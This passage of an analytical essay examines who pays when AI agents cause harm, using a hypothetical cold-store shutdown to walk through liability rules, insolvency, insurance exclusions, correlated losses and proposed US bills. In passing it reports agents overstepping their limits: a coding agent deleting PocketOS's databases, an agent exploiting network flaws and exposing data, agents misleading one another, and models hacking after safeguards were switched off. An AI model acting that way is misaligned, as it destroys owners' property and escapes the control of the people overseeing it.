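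Both defences depend on the defendants having done something wrong, so neither gives a good reason to hold an operator liable if it monitored its agent carefully and limited the agent's permissions. Lord Bingham also relied on the employers' duty to protect their own workers from this very disease, and a logistics firm has no such relationship with strangers who keep goods at a port.

But innocent operators should find it easier to clear themselves than DES makers did, because those companies kept no records of who took their pills. An operator with tamper-evident logs can show that its agent sent the port nothing that day. The cost of these rules would then fall mainly on operators without reliable records, which would give them a reason to start keeping some.

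### Treating a group of agents like a firm

A court could avoid dividing liability if the law treated the group of agents as one defendant. *Distributional AGI Safety* compares groups of agents to corporations, because a group can do things that none of its members could do alone, and suggests that some groups may operate as fully automated firms. But unlike a company, a pair of agents that exchange messages for an hour has no known owners, no address for legal papers and no assets of its own.

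Courts have occasionally treated an industry as something close to a single defendant. In a 1972 case that *Sindell* discusses, blasting caps had injured 13 children in 12 explosions. Six manufacturers made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The court held that they could jointly control the risk, so if the children proved that one of the six had made the caps, each manufacturer would have to clear itself. In *Sindell*, the California court refused to extend this reasoning to 200 drug makers. Unlike agents that meet on the open internet, an agent marketplace with a few operators and common safety rules is fairly similar to the blasting-cap industry.

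Corporate status could even leave victims worse off, because shareholders usually aren't liable for a company's debts. If the law treated the dispatch agent and the port's agent as a company with no assets, and protected the firm and the port as its shareholders, the owners who were harmed would collect nothing.

A general partnership is a better model, since partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts. This model would also go further than joint and several liability, because the logistics firm would have to pay for the port's carelessness even if the firm itself had been careful. Companies might then let their agents deal only with agents whose operators they trust.

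## Checking whether the liable party has the money

After a court has decided how much each company owes, the owners of the goods still have to collect the money. The logistics firm has $40m in assets and a $10m policy, so if it is liable for the whole $100m, half goes unpaid. A firm that cannot pay for the full loss also has less reason to prevent it.

### Why a firm with few assets takes too little care

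Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) makes this argument with an economic model in which a firm can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. The best level of care for society minimises c + p(c) × L, where c is the cost of care, p(c) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. But a firm with assets A smaller than L can pay only A. If it has to pay for every accident it causes and cares only about its average costs, it minimises c + p(c) × A instead. A firm with $40m therefore takes the same care to avoid a $100m loss as a $40m one.

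Suppose a safeguard for the dispatch agent costs $1m a year and cuts the yearly chance of the cold-store loss from 2% to 0.5%. The expected yearly loss falls from $2m to $0.5m, so spending $1m saves society $1.5m in expected losses. Assume for now that the firm has no insurance and that nobody else is liable.

Under strict liability, buying the safeguard lowers the firm's chance of losing its assets, A, by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.015 × A. That exceeds the safeguard's $1m cost only if A is above $66.7m. A firm with $40m in assets would save $600,000 on average, so it would not buy the safeguard.

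Under negligence, a firm that buys the safeguard owes nothing even if the accident happens. Buying it therefore removes the firm's 2% chance of losing its assets, A. That is worth 0.02 × A, which exceeds the safeguard's $1m cost if A is above $50m. The firm with $40m would save only $800,000, so it skips the safeguard under this rule too. A firm with $60m would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability.

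Negligence better preserves the firm's incentive to take care because doing so removes all of its liability, whereas under strict liability the firm still pays for accidents that care fails to prevent. But under negligence, the victims of those accidents get nothing. The table shows both effects, with the average yearly loss that victims would bear.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability: safeguard? | Victims' unpaid loss per year | Negligence: safeguard? | Victims' unpaid loss per year |
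|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | No | $1.2m | No | $1.2m |
| $60m | No | $0.8m | Yes | $0.5m |
| $80m | Yes | $0.1m | Yes | $0.5m |
| $100m | Yes | $0 | Yes | $0.5m |

If the defendant has $60m, victims do better on average under negligence because there are fewer accidents, even though they recover nothing once the firm has bought the safeguard. If it has $80m, they do much better under strict liability. A legislator choosing between the rules would therefore want to know how rich the typical deployer is.

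### Objections to the calculation

Shavell assumed for simplicity that care doesn't use up the firm's money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the ranking of the two rules can reverse if it does. In this example, a firm that pays for the safeguard out of its own assets has $1m less to lose in an accident, which only lowers the strict liability threshold from $66.7m to about $66.3m and leaves the negligence threshold at $50m.

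A more serious problem is that the advantage of negligence depends on victims being able to prove that the safeguard was missing. Poor logs can make this hard to prove, which can weaken a firm's incentive to take care as much as a lack of money does. If victims could prove it only half the time, skipping the safeguard would cost the firm an average of 0.01 × A. No firm owes more than the $100m loss, so this average could never exceed $1m, and even the richest firm would gain nothing by buying the safeguard.

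But a firm may have more to lose than its assets. If bankruptcy would also cost its shareholders $15m in future profits, the firm with $40m would act as if it had $55m and buy the safeguard under a negligence rule. Its managers may also fear for their jobs and reputations. The model probably describes a firm with little future business better than one with a reputation to protect.

The $10m policy changes little, because in a $100m accident the insurer pays $10m and the firm still loses everything it has. If the insurer notices the safeguard and cuts the premium by the full amount it expects to save, the firm's total saving rises to $750,000 under strict liability and to exactly $1m under negligence, so the firm would break even on the safeguard at best.

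The firm also has little reason to buy more cover. Without the safeguard, a fair premium for $100m of cover is $2m a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only $800,000. The other $1.2m would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Governments can respond by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two remedies. Bearing only part of the loss can also lead firms to take up activities whose risks outweigh their benefits.

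### Net assets

A claimant's lawyer would start with the defendant's latest accounts, but the total assets listed there are more than victims can collect. Suppose a bank has lent the logistics firm $15m, secured on its warehouses and lorries. The bank is paid first, which leaves $25m. If the firm also owes $10m to suppliers with no security, they share the $25m with the owners of the goods, who are still owed $90m after the insurer has paid, in proportion to what each is owed. The owners receive $22.5m from the firm, and the uncovered loss rises from $50m to $67.5m.

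Even these figures may be too high. Accounts usually value a lorry as part of a working business, and a forced sale may bring in much less. A lawsuit can also last for years, during which the firm may lose money or pay dividends. Courts can sometimes freeze assets or reverse payments made to keep money from creditors, so it helps to investigate early.

Debt also weakens the incentive to take care. With the bank loan alone, the shareholders have $25m to lose instead of $40m, and the safeguard is worth $500,000 to them under a negligence rule.

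### Subsidiaries and limited liability

The company that runs the agent may be a small part of a rich group. Limited liability usually shields a parent company, as a shareholder, from its subsidiary's debts. If a group worth $500m runs its dispatch agent through a subsidiary with $2m, claimants can normally collect only the $2m and any insurance. To the subsidiary alone, the $1m safeguard is worth at most $40,000 a year.

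Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making a shareholder pay the company's debts. They usually want evidence that someone misused the company, and seldom do this just because the company is short of money. Shavell lists veil piercing among the possible remedies, and notes that extending liability reduces risk if the additional party has assets of its own and can control the injurer's actions.

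The owners may have an easier way to get the parent's money. If the parent's staff chose the agent's permissions, the parent may have been careless itself, and the owners could sue it directly. The parent may also have guaranteed the subsidiary's contracts. So the lawyer needs to know which company signed each contract, which one controlled the agent, and which one holds the group's money.

### Supplier caps and promises to cover losses

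A deployer's right to recover money from its suppliers is also an asset, though a contract cap like the integrator's $200,000 can keep its value low.

Such caps may not fully protect suppliers when agents cause harm. Anthropic warned investors that the caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. If a cap failed, it would help victims indirectly, because a deployer that recovers more from its supplier has more money to pay them.

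An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal liability. If the integrator had promised to cover up to $20m of the firm's liability to outsiders, and could afford it, the uncovered loss would fall from $50m to $30m. That depends on the indemnity's wording, since many AI suppliers' indemnities cover copyright claims but not spoiled goods.

Indemnities can also strain the company that gives them. Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed some with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). If one flaw in a model injured the customers of a thousand deployers, those deployers might all claim indemnity from the same supplier at once. A lawyer who finds a generous indemnity should therefore ask how many of the supplier's other customers have one.

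### Small deployers and anonymous individuals

A start-up with $2m is in much the same position as the subsidiary, except that it has no rich parent to pursue. Its accounts may also be a poor guide to what it could pay, because the value of a young software company often lies in its staff, who can leave, and its code, which may fetch little in bankruptcy.

An individual who runs an agent anonymously also has to be traced. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate defendants who cannot be found from defendants who cannot pay, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. Suppose an individual has $50,000 in savings, a one in ten chance of being found, and a 2% yearly risk of causing the $100m loss. That person can expect to pay an average of $100 a year.

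Better tracing could raise this to $1,000, still far too little to justify a $1m safeguard, and victims could never collect more than $50,000. If the individual had $100m, tracing would be the only obstacle. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of terrorists who use AI to build weapons. They are unlikely to have enough assets within a court's reach to pay for much of the damage, so a large award wouldn't deter them. In such cases, compensation has to come from someone else, such as the developer, if the law makes it liable.

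### A large developer's finances

If a court held a large developer such as Anthropic jointly liable for the shutdown, by contrast, the cold-store owners could collect the full $100m. In an amended filing for its share sale on 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567m on third-quarter revenue of $17bn. But it had $146.6bn in liquidity at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The cold-store loss is less than 0.1% of that sum.

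The net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3bn, but most of it came from an accounting charge on convertible notes. The company's future bills matter more to a claimant. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4bn, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and $70bn of it was due within 12 months (Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026)). The total excludes a further $150bn to $175bn in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

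Most of these commitments are for services Anthropic has not yet received, so they differ from a bank loan, which is already owed. But if the company failed, suppliers could claim compensation for broken contracts and compete with injured people for the same money.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright lawsuit over its training data. Sellers reports that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. The cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, writing in Tufts Now, says the company was reportedly using some of its own funds, though the share was unclear. She adds that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money for legal claims because they can't buy enough insurance.

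The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later it was about 1% of the company's liquidity. A developer's ability to pay can therefore change quickly, and much of it depends on whether investors will supply more money. They might be less willing to do so after a disaster involving the company's own agents.

### Losses too large for a developer such as Anthropic

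A loss above $146.6bn would have exceeded Anthropic's liquidity in September, and that figure includes a credit line that lenders might not keep open after a catastrophe. The company has since sold shares in an offering that raised $81.3bn in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for them to sell some of their own shares.

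Counting the whole amount gives about $228bn in cash and credit. If Anthropic also had to pay the $70bn due within a year, and its revenue covered only its other costs, about $158bn would be left. So a loss of $160bn could exceed what the company has available, and a loss of $230bn almost certainly would. Insurance might not add much, because Anthropic says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

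Weil and colleagues think catastrophic damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure failed. A $300bn loss would exceed the company's cash and credit by at least $72bn. The company could try to raise the rest by selling more shares. The November sale valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), but the share price would probably fall sharply after such an accident. A bankruptcy court might give victims shares in the reorganised company instead of cash, and those shares would be worth only what the surviving business could earn.

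The valuation matters more for the incentive to take care. Shareholders with $1.5 trillion to lose have a strong reason to prevent a $300bn accident, even if the company couldn't find $300bn in cash afterwards. The incentive weakens for losses larger than the company's value. If an accident could do $3 trillion of damage, shareholders could lose at most half that, so a safeguard would be worth only half as much to them as to society.

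## Checking what insurance covers and what insurers refuse

In most of the examples so far, the logistics firm's insurer pays its full $10m. But it will pay only if the loss falls within the wording of a policy, and a company that deploys agents usually holds several policies with different wordings. A lawyer for the owners of the goods should ask for all of them, including the endorsements, which are the insurer's amendments to its standard text.

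### Four policies and their triggers

General liability insurance pays when the policyholder accidentally injures people or damages their property. It also covers some other wrongs, such as defamation. Spoiled food is damaged property, so the owners would look to this policy first. But the standard American policy excludes property in the policyholder's care. If the owners had handed their goods to the firm for storage, the firm would need separate warehouse insurance.

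Cyber insurance mainly covers the policyholder's own costs after an attack or outage, such as lost business, investigations and system repairs. According to *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cover often depends on how the policy defines terms such as "security failure" or "unauthorized access", and these definitions vary between policies.

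Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers claims that the policyholder's technology or professional services were faulty. Li's example is an agent that works for a claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Directors and officers insurance (D&O) covers claims that a company's leaders mismanaged it.

The table applies the usual terms of these policies to the cold store and to PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its databases.

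| Policy | Spoiled goods in the cold store | Deleted databases at PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Pays, unless the goods were in the firm's care or the policy excludes AI | Pays nothing, because the loss was PocketOS's own |
| Cyber | Probably pays nothing, because nobody broke in | Pays only if the policy covers failures without an intruder |
| Tech E&O | Probably pays nothing, because these policies usually exclude property damage | Pays only if PocketOS's customers sue |
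| D&O | Pays only if someone sues the firm's directors, and not for the goods | Pays only if someone sues PocketOS's directors |

Coverage can also depend on when a claim is made. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, an insurance lawyer at Reed Smith, explains that D&O and E&O policies usually apply to claims made while the policy is in force. General liability policies usually apply to accidents that happen while the policy is in force, however late the claim arrives.

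Suppose the cold store fails in November, the firm's insurers add AI exclusions when the policies renew in January, and the owners sue in March. The old general liability policy, which has no AI exclusion, still applies. But the new wording would apply to a claim under the firm's E&O policy, even though the mistake happened before the renewal. Many E&O policies let a company report a likely claim before it is made, so the firm should do that before January.

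Halbreich also warns of a gap after mergers. The old policy may exclude any claim involving conduct after the merger, while the new policy may exclude any claim involving conduct before it. If an agent repeats the same mistake before and after the merger, the company could have no cover for the resulting claim.

### Losses with no attacker

Morgan Lewis describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to find and repair security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. No hacker is involved, and the agent had permission to be on the network, but a cyber policy might still pay because a data breach can trigger such policies. Some policies also cover outages caused by faulty software or human error.

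Insurers are less likely to pay when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision within its authority, because they may treat the decision as an ordinary business mistake. The cold-store shutdown is close to this case, since both agents used a channel that their operators had agreed on. If the general liability policy excludes AI, or the goods were in the firm's care, the firm could hold all four policies and still collect nothing for the goods.

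A company may not know whether its insurance covers harm by an AI agent until it makes a claim. The insurer Chubb expects disputes over which policy covers an incident and how its definitions apply. It notes that one AI incident can trigger several policies, which gives each insurer a reason to argue that another should pay. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of human approvals. These logs can help a company collect on its insurance, as well as help a victim prove a claim against it.

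### Silent cover

Insurance cover for AI is "silent" when a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, which leaves room to dispute whether the policy covers an agent's mistake. The insurer may owe money for a risk it never priced. It also can't tell how much of that risk it has taken on, because AI claims are scattered among its other business.

More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026, according to Trout and colleagues. They cite a fact sheet from the insurance broker Aon but give no calculation. Their report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the lead author and sells insurance for AI agents. Three co-authors work for Aon, which would earn commission on new policies. Some industry figures call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry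 May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, which relays a Financial Times report of 14 July.

The exact percentage deserves little weight, but there is little doubt that silent cover exists. The law firm Fenwick also describes it, mostly in cyber and tech E&O policies, and thinks it is rapidly ending. The 90% figure measures how much risk falls under unclear wording, not what share of claims insurers would pay.

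Trout and colleagues also cite two surveys as a sign that insurers underestimate AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues may be right, but the surveys covered different companies, and "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature".

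Silent cover can help victims in the short run, because many American courts read an ambiguous policy in the policyholder's favour. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that businesses hit by early cyberattacks successfully argued that their ordinary policies covered the damage, because nothing in the text excluded it. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses from those policies and selling separate cover, and they have begun to do the same with AI.

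### Exclusions since January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued endorsements that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies from January 2026 to exclude generative AI. According to Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, insurers can use the wording to exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes some kinds of defamation.

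The wording defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition, even if the harm came from something it did rather than something it wrote. Trout and colleagues object that the definition puts chatbots and agents in one category although their risks differ.

Several insurers have also drafted their own exclusions, which American state regulators generally have to approve. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked to limit their liability for mistakes by agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that AI was too much of a "black box". Trout and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance to the list, and report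 that regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusions. Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, so the figure doesn't show how many policies contain one.

One lawsuit helps explain the insurers' concern. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110m over a statement in an AI search summary that a state attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says the statement was false and cost it $24m in sales in 2024. Ordinary general liability insurance can cover defamation claims like this, and an AI system can repeat the same kind of error about thousands of businesses.

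According to research by the broker Willis, cited by Rosanes, professional liability insurers went from saying nothing about AI in January 2025 to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely by January 2026. Companies with explicit cover are better off than before. A company that renews its policy without reading the endorsements may now have less cover than it thinks, and anyone its agent injures may also be less protected than they think.

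### New wording in cyber policies

Cyber insurers have been less inclined to exclude AI. Reuters reported on 27 August 2026 that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their policies and adapting the wording to autonomous systems (republished by Carrier Management, 2026). Most of the changes clarify how existing cover applies. QBE says a conventional cyber incident is still covered if AI triggered it. Beazley says it is developing new cover because its customers want broad policies to include AI risks.

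These assurances concern conventional incidents, so they would not help in the cold-store case. Jenny Soubra, of the insurance data company Verisk, told Reuters that some insurers were discussing two targeted exclusions. One would apply when the failure of a single model or platform hits many companies at once. The other would apply when an agent acts as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may class as a non-cyber event. Together, they would remove coverage for the losses most distinctive of AI agents.

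A clarification can also lower the amount an insurer pays. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that QBE had introduced a sub-limit (a lower ceiling for one type of loss) for "LLMjacking", in which criminals run up charges on a company's AI models. A $5m policy would pay only about $250,000 for such losses, or 5%, although the same report puts QBE's and Beazley's AI sub-limits at roughly 10%. Beazley's applied to losses from regulatory breaches, and the company said it was still a draft and not in any active policy.

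Both insurers can fairly say that a sub-limit confirms that a policy covers AI, but brokers and policyholders' lawyers worry that insurers will later extend these sub-limits to other AI losses. QBE's current sub-limit is for LLMjacking, which involves a criminal, so it does not apply when an agent makes a mistake.

### Specialist AI policies

Some insurers now sell separate policies for AI. PYMNTS, citing The Information, lists Munich Re, Armilla, Corgi, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker, with limits from $2m to $50m and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. Other insurers add AI cover to existing policies, often with a sub-limit. Specialist policies typically cover false output, underperforming models, leaked data and copyright infringement.

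A specialist policy could cut the uncovered loss in the cold-store case from $60m to $10m, even if the general liability policy excluded AI. The specialist policy would pay $50m and the firm's assets would raise $40m. If the $10m general liability policy paid as well, the owners would recover everything. But a specialist policy written for false output and leaked data may not cover spoiled food, however high its limit, so the firm should check that the policy covers property damage before buying it.

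AIUC combines insurance with its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and with independent audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's prices reflect how safe the system is. To earn the AIUC-1 certificate, an agent has to reach set scores in standardised tests, which AIUC repeats every quarter. The traditional yearly questionnaires would miss most of what changes in an agent between renewals.

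Specialist policies have their own exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers refuse to cover losses that originate in the underlying model, because one flaw there could affect thousands of policyholders. They concede that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's configuration caused a loss. The developer could then deny blame and the deployer's insurer could refuse to pay, leaving the deployer with too little evidence to challenge either.

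Insurers also ask applicants how they control their agents, and Halbreich warns that the answers can become warranties, promises that an insurer can use to deny a claim. If the firm had written that a person approves every message to the port, but nobody did, its insurer might refuse to pay for the shutdown. The owners of the goods, who never saw the form, would then lose money.

### What makes a risk uninsurable

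A risk is uninsurable if cover would cost more than buyers will pay. Trout and colleagues list the features that keep the price down:

- Many policyholders face the risk, and their losses are independent.
- Losses are accidental.
- The time, place, amount and cause of each loss are clear.
- Insurers can calculate the chance of a loss.
- Buyers can afford the premium.

Harm by AI agents is hard to insure for several reasons. The cause of a loss may be unclear, and few insurers have enough claims data to estimate the risk. Agents also differ greatly in ways that an insurer can't easily see. Suppose half of all deployers have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1m loss and the careless half have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone the average, $10,000. The careful deployers expect to lose only $5,000, so many don't buy. The insurer is left with mostly careless ones,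 who cost it an average of $15,000 each, and has to raise its price. Economists call this adverse selection. Better tests can reduce it by letting the insurer charge each group a price that matches its risk.

Linked losses are harder to deal with, because they can make a risk uninsurable even if the insurer knows every probability exactly.

### Ten thousand policies on one model

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each insured agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1m loss. On average, 100 agents cause a loss each year, and the insurer pays $100m. It needs at least $10,000 a year from each policyholder to cover these losses.

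If the agents fail independently, the yearly total stays close to the average. The standard deviation of the number of failures is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Losses at that threshold (the 99.5th percentile) are about $126m here, so the insurer needs about $26m beyond its premiums.

Now suppose every agent runs on the same model, and one flaw makes them all fail together. The chance of failure is still 1% a year and the expected loss is still $100m, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10bn in the year the flaw strikes. The insurer must hold enough money to survive a 1-in-200 year. A 1-in-100 loss is more likely than that, so the insurer needs $9.9bn beyond its $100m in premiums to cover it.

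If investors demand a return on that capital 8 percentage points a year higher than safe assets earn, each premium rises by about $208 when failures are independent and by $79,200 when they are linked. Insuring the same average loss of $10,000 then costs about $10,200 in the first case and $89,200 in the second. Each deployer could keep its own $1m in reserve for about $90,000 a year, including the expected loss, so pooling linked risks would save almost nothing.

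Real portfolios fall somewhere between these extremes.

| How the 10,000 agents fail | Expected yearly loss | Bad year (99.5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $100m | $126m |
| In three equal groups, each on its own model | $100m | $3.3bn |
| All together | $100m | $10bn |
| 0.9% chance alone, 0.1% chance all together | $100m | $116m |

Three groups are a reasonable starting point because Trout and colleagues attribute more than 80% of business use to three model providers. Spreading policies across them cuts the cost of a bad year by two-thirds, but that cost is still 26 times what it would be if failures were independent.

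In the mixed case, the 1-in-200 test makes the insurer look safer than it would if every failure were independent. The test misses the shared flaw because it strikes only once in 1,000 years on average, but the loss would still be $10bn. That is about two-thirds of the nearly $15bn that Munich Re estimates the world paid for cyber insurance in 2025. An insurer or regulator that relied on the test alone could let a lot of this risk build up.

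One flaw is unlikely to make every agent on a model fail. Trout and colleagues point out that each provider runs several families of models, that most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and that companies patch flaws quickly. But agents on different models can share a cloud service or a communication standard, and one appeal ruling could make thousands of deployers liable at once. Even without an attacker or an AI agent, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost some tens of billions of dollars in the US, Trout and colleagues estimate.

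### Missing data and linked losses

Insurers can solve some of these problems with experience. If an insurer covers 10,000 independent agents and estimates that each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, it expects about 100 claims in the first year. If the true chance is 2%, it sees about 200 and can correct its prices at the next renewal. Allianz's *AI Risk* says losses are still comparatively low but tend to lag behind adoption, so early prices may well be wrong. Insurers can recover from these errors if they keep their coverage limits small at first.

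But the data may go out of date before it is useful. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If a claim takes a year to settle, the company has probably replaced the agent by then. Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on tests of the current system, and they cite nuclear power as a precedent. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated about one serious reactor incident per 400 years of operation, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

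That precedent supports testing, but a reactor changes slowly and stays in one place. Insurers will probably find it easiest to price coverage for agents that do one narrow job with fixed permissions. Coverage will be much harder to price for general-purpose agents whose tools and tasks change every month.

More claims data helps an insurer far less when losses are linked. If all 10,000 agents run on one model and can fail only together, each year gives the insurer one observation, not 10,000. If the yearly chance of failure is 1%, the insurer has a 90% chance of seeing no failure in ten years. If it is 2%, that chance is still 82%. Ten years without a failure would therefore hardly help the insurer tell which rate is right, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. Even with perfect data, the insurer would still need $9.9bn in capital.

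The insurer can limit a linked loss by selling fewer policies, spreading them over more models, lowering its limits or excluding shared failures. All of these except spreading leave deployers and their victims with more of the loss. Cyber insurance suggests that the uninsured share can be large. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that, after decades on the market, it covers only 1% to 10% of cyber losses across the economy. They still think agent policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. AIUC would profit from that market, and their forecast depends on cooperation that Trout and colleagues admit cyber insurers were slow to achieve.

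For the largest disasters, they expect private insurers to offer limited cover up to about $50bn and almost none above that. An industry pool or the state would have to cover larger losses.

The $100m cold-store loss is far below that level, and insurers could easily absorb it. But nobody has claims data on agents from different companies that mislead each other, and Trout and colleagues say it is an open question how policies treat such interactions. If each shutdown had its own local cause, a few years of claims might be enough to set a price. If hundreds of ports and logistics firms ran the same two agents, though, one bad exchange could recur at all of them in the same week. The insurer would then face a multibillion-dollar loss, and because the claims shared one cause, they would count as only one observation for setting a price.

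## Changing the law so that someone is always liable

In the hardest version of the cold-store case, the logistics firm and the port both took reasonable care, and owners without a contract recover nothing. A legislature could prevent this by deciding in advance who pays for harm by an agent. Members of Congress have proposed several such rules since September 2025, and legal scholars have proposed others, but none is law. On 2 December, Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain, especially for model developers.

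The table applies the main proposals to this version of the case.

| Rule | Status | Who pays the owners | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for an agent's hacking (AI Agent Accountability Act) | Senate bill, announced 1 October 2026 | Nobody, because neither agent hacked anything | All harm other than hacking |
| Developer liability despite reasonable care (CLAIM Act) | House discussion draft, 7 October 2026 | The developer | A developer with too little money |
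| AI as a product (AI LEAD Act) | Senate bill, referred to committee | The integrator or developer, if the agent was defective | Harm by agents without a defect |
| An agent's conduct treated as its company's | Scholars' proposal | Probably the port | Harm by agents that did nothing wrong |
| Legal duties for agents | Scholars' proposal | Whoever answers for an agent that broke a duty | Harm that breaks no duty |
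| Legal personhood with assets | No bill | The agent, up to what it owns | Any loss above that |

### Liability for an agent's hacking

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the day after Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. Their release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the bill "announced", but Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced it.

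According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Operators, the bill's word for deployers, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew or should have known that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute either group.

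The words "should have known" matter most for victims, because a claimant could win against a developer without proving that any human wanted the break-in. The test for holding operators liable is harder to meet, so the Australian who asked his agent for a place in a full fitness class would probably not be liable, but the developer might be.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both operator and developer, and it knew that its models could hack because it was testing that ability. The dispute would be over whether an isolated test environment was a reasonable safeguard after OpenAI had switched off other safeguards. So the bill would remove the problem of intent, but the claimant would still have to prove a lack of care. Murphy also wants executives to face possible prison sentences, which might make companies more careful but wouldn't compensate victims.

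### Developer liability despite reasonable care

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before a member introduces a bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

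Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care. The cold-store owners would no longer have to find a precaution that somebody had neglected, but they would still have to prove that the agents caused the shutdown. If the two agents ran on different companies' models, a court would have to divide the $100m between the two developers.

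*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) proposes a narrower version that covers only catastrophic harm. This model bill for state legislatures would treat frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as an ultrahazardous activity and make its developers strictly liable for such harm. The rationale is that no victim, deployer or other company down the supply chain could absorb or insure losses on that scale. This rule might not help the cold-store owners either, because losing a hundred million dollars' worth of frozen food may not count as a catastrophe.

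### AI as a product

Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) in September 2025. Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, for which a parent can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). The bill is partly based on a model law by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

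The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so the integrator could count as one too. A claimant can sue a developer over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer is liable for such a defect even if it took all possible care.

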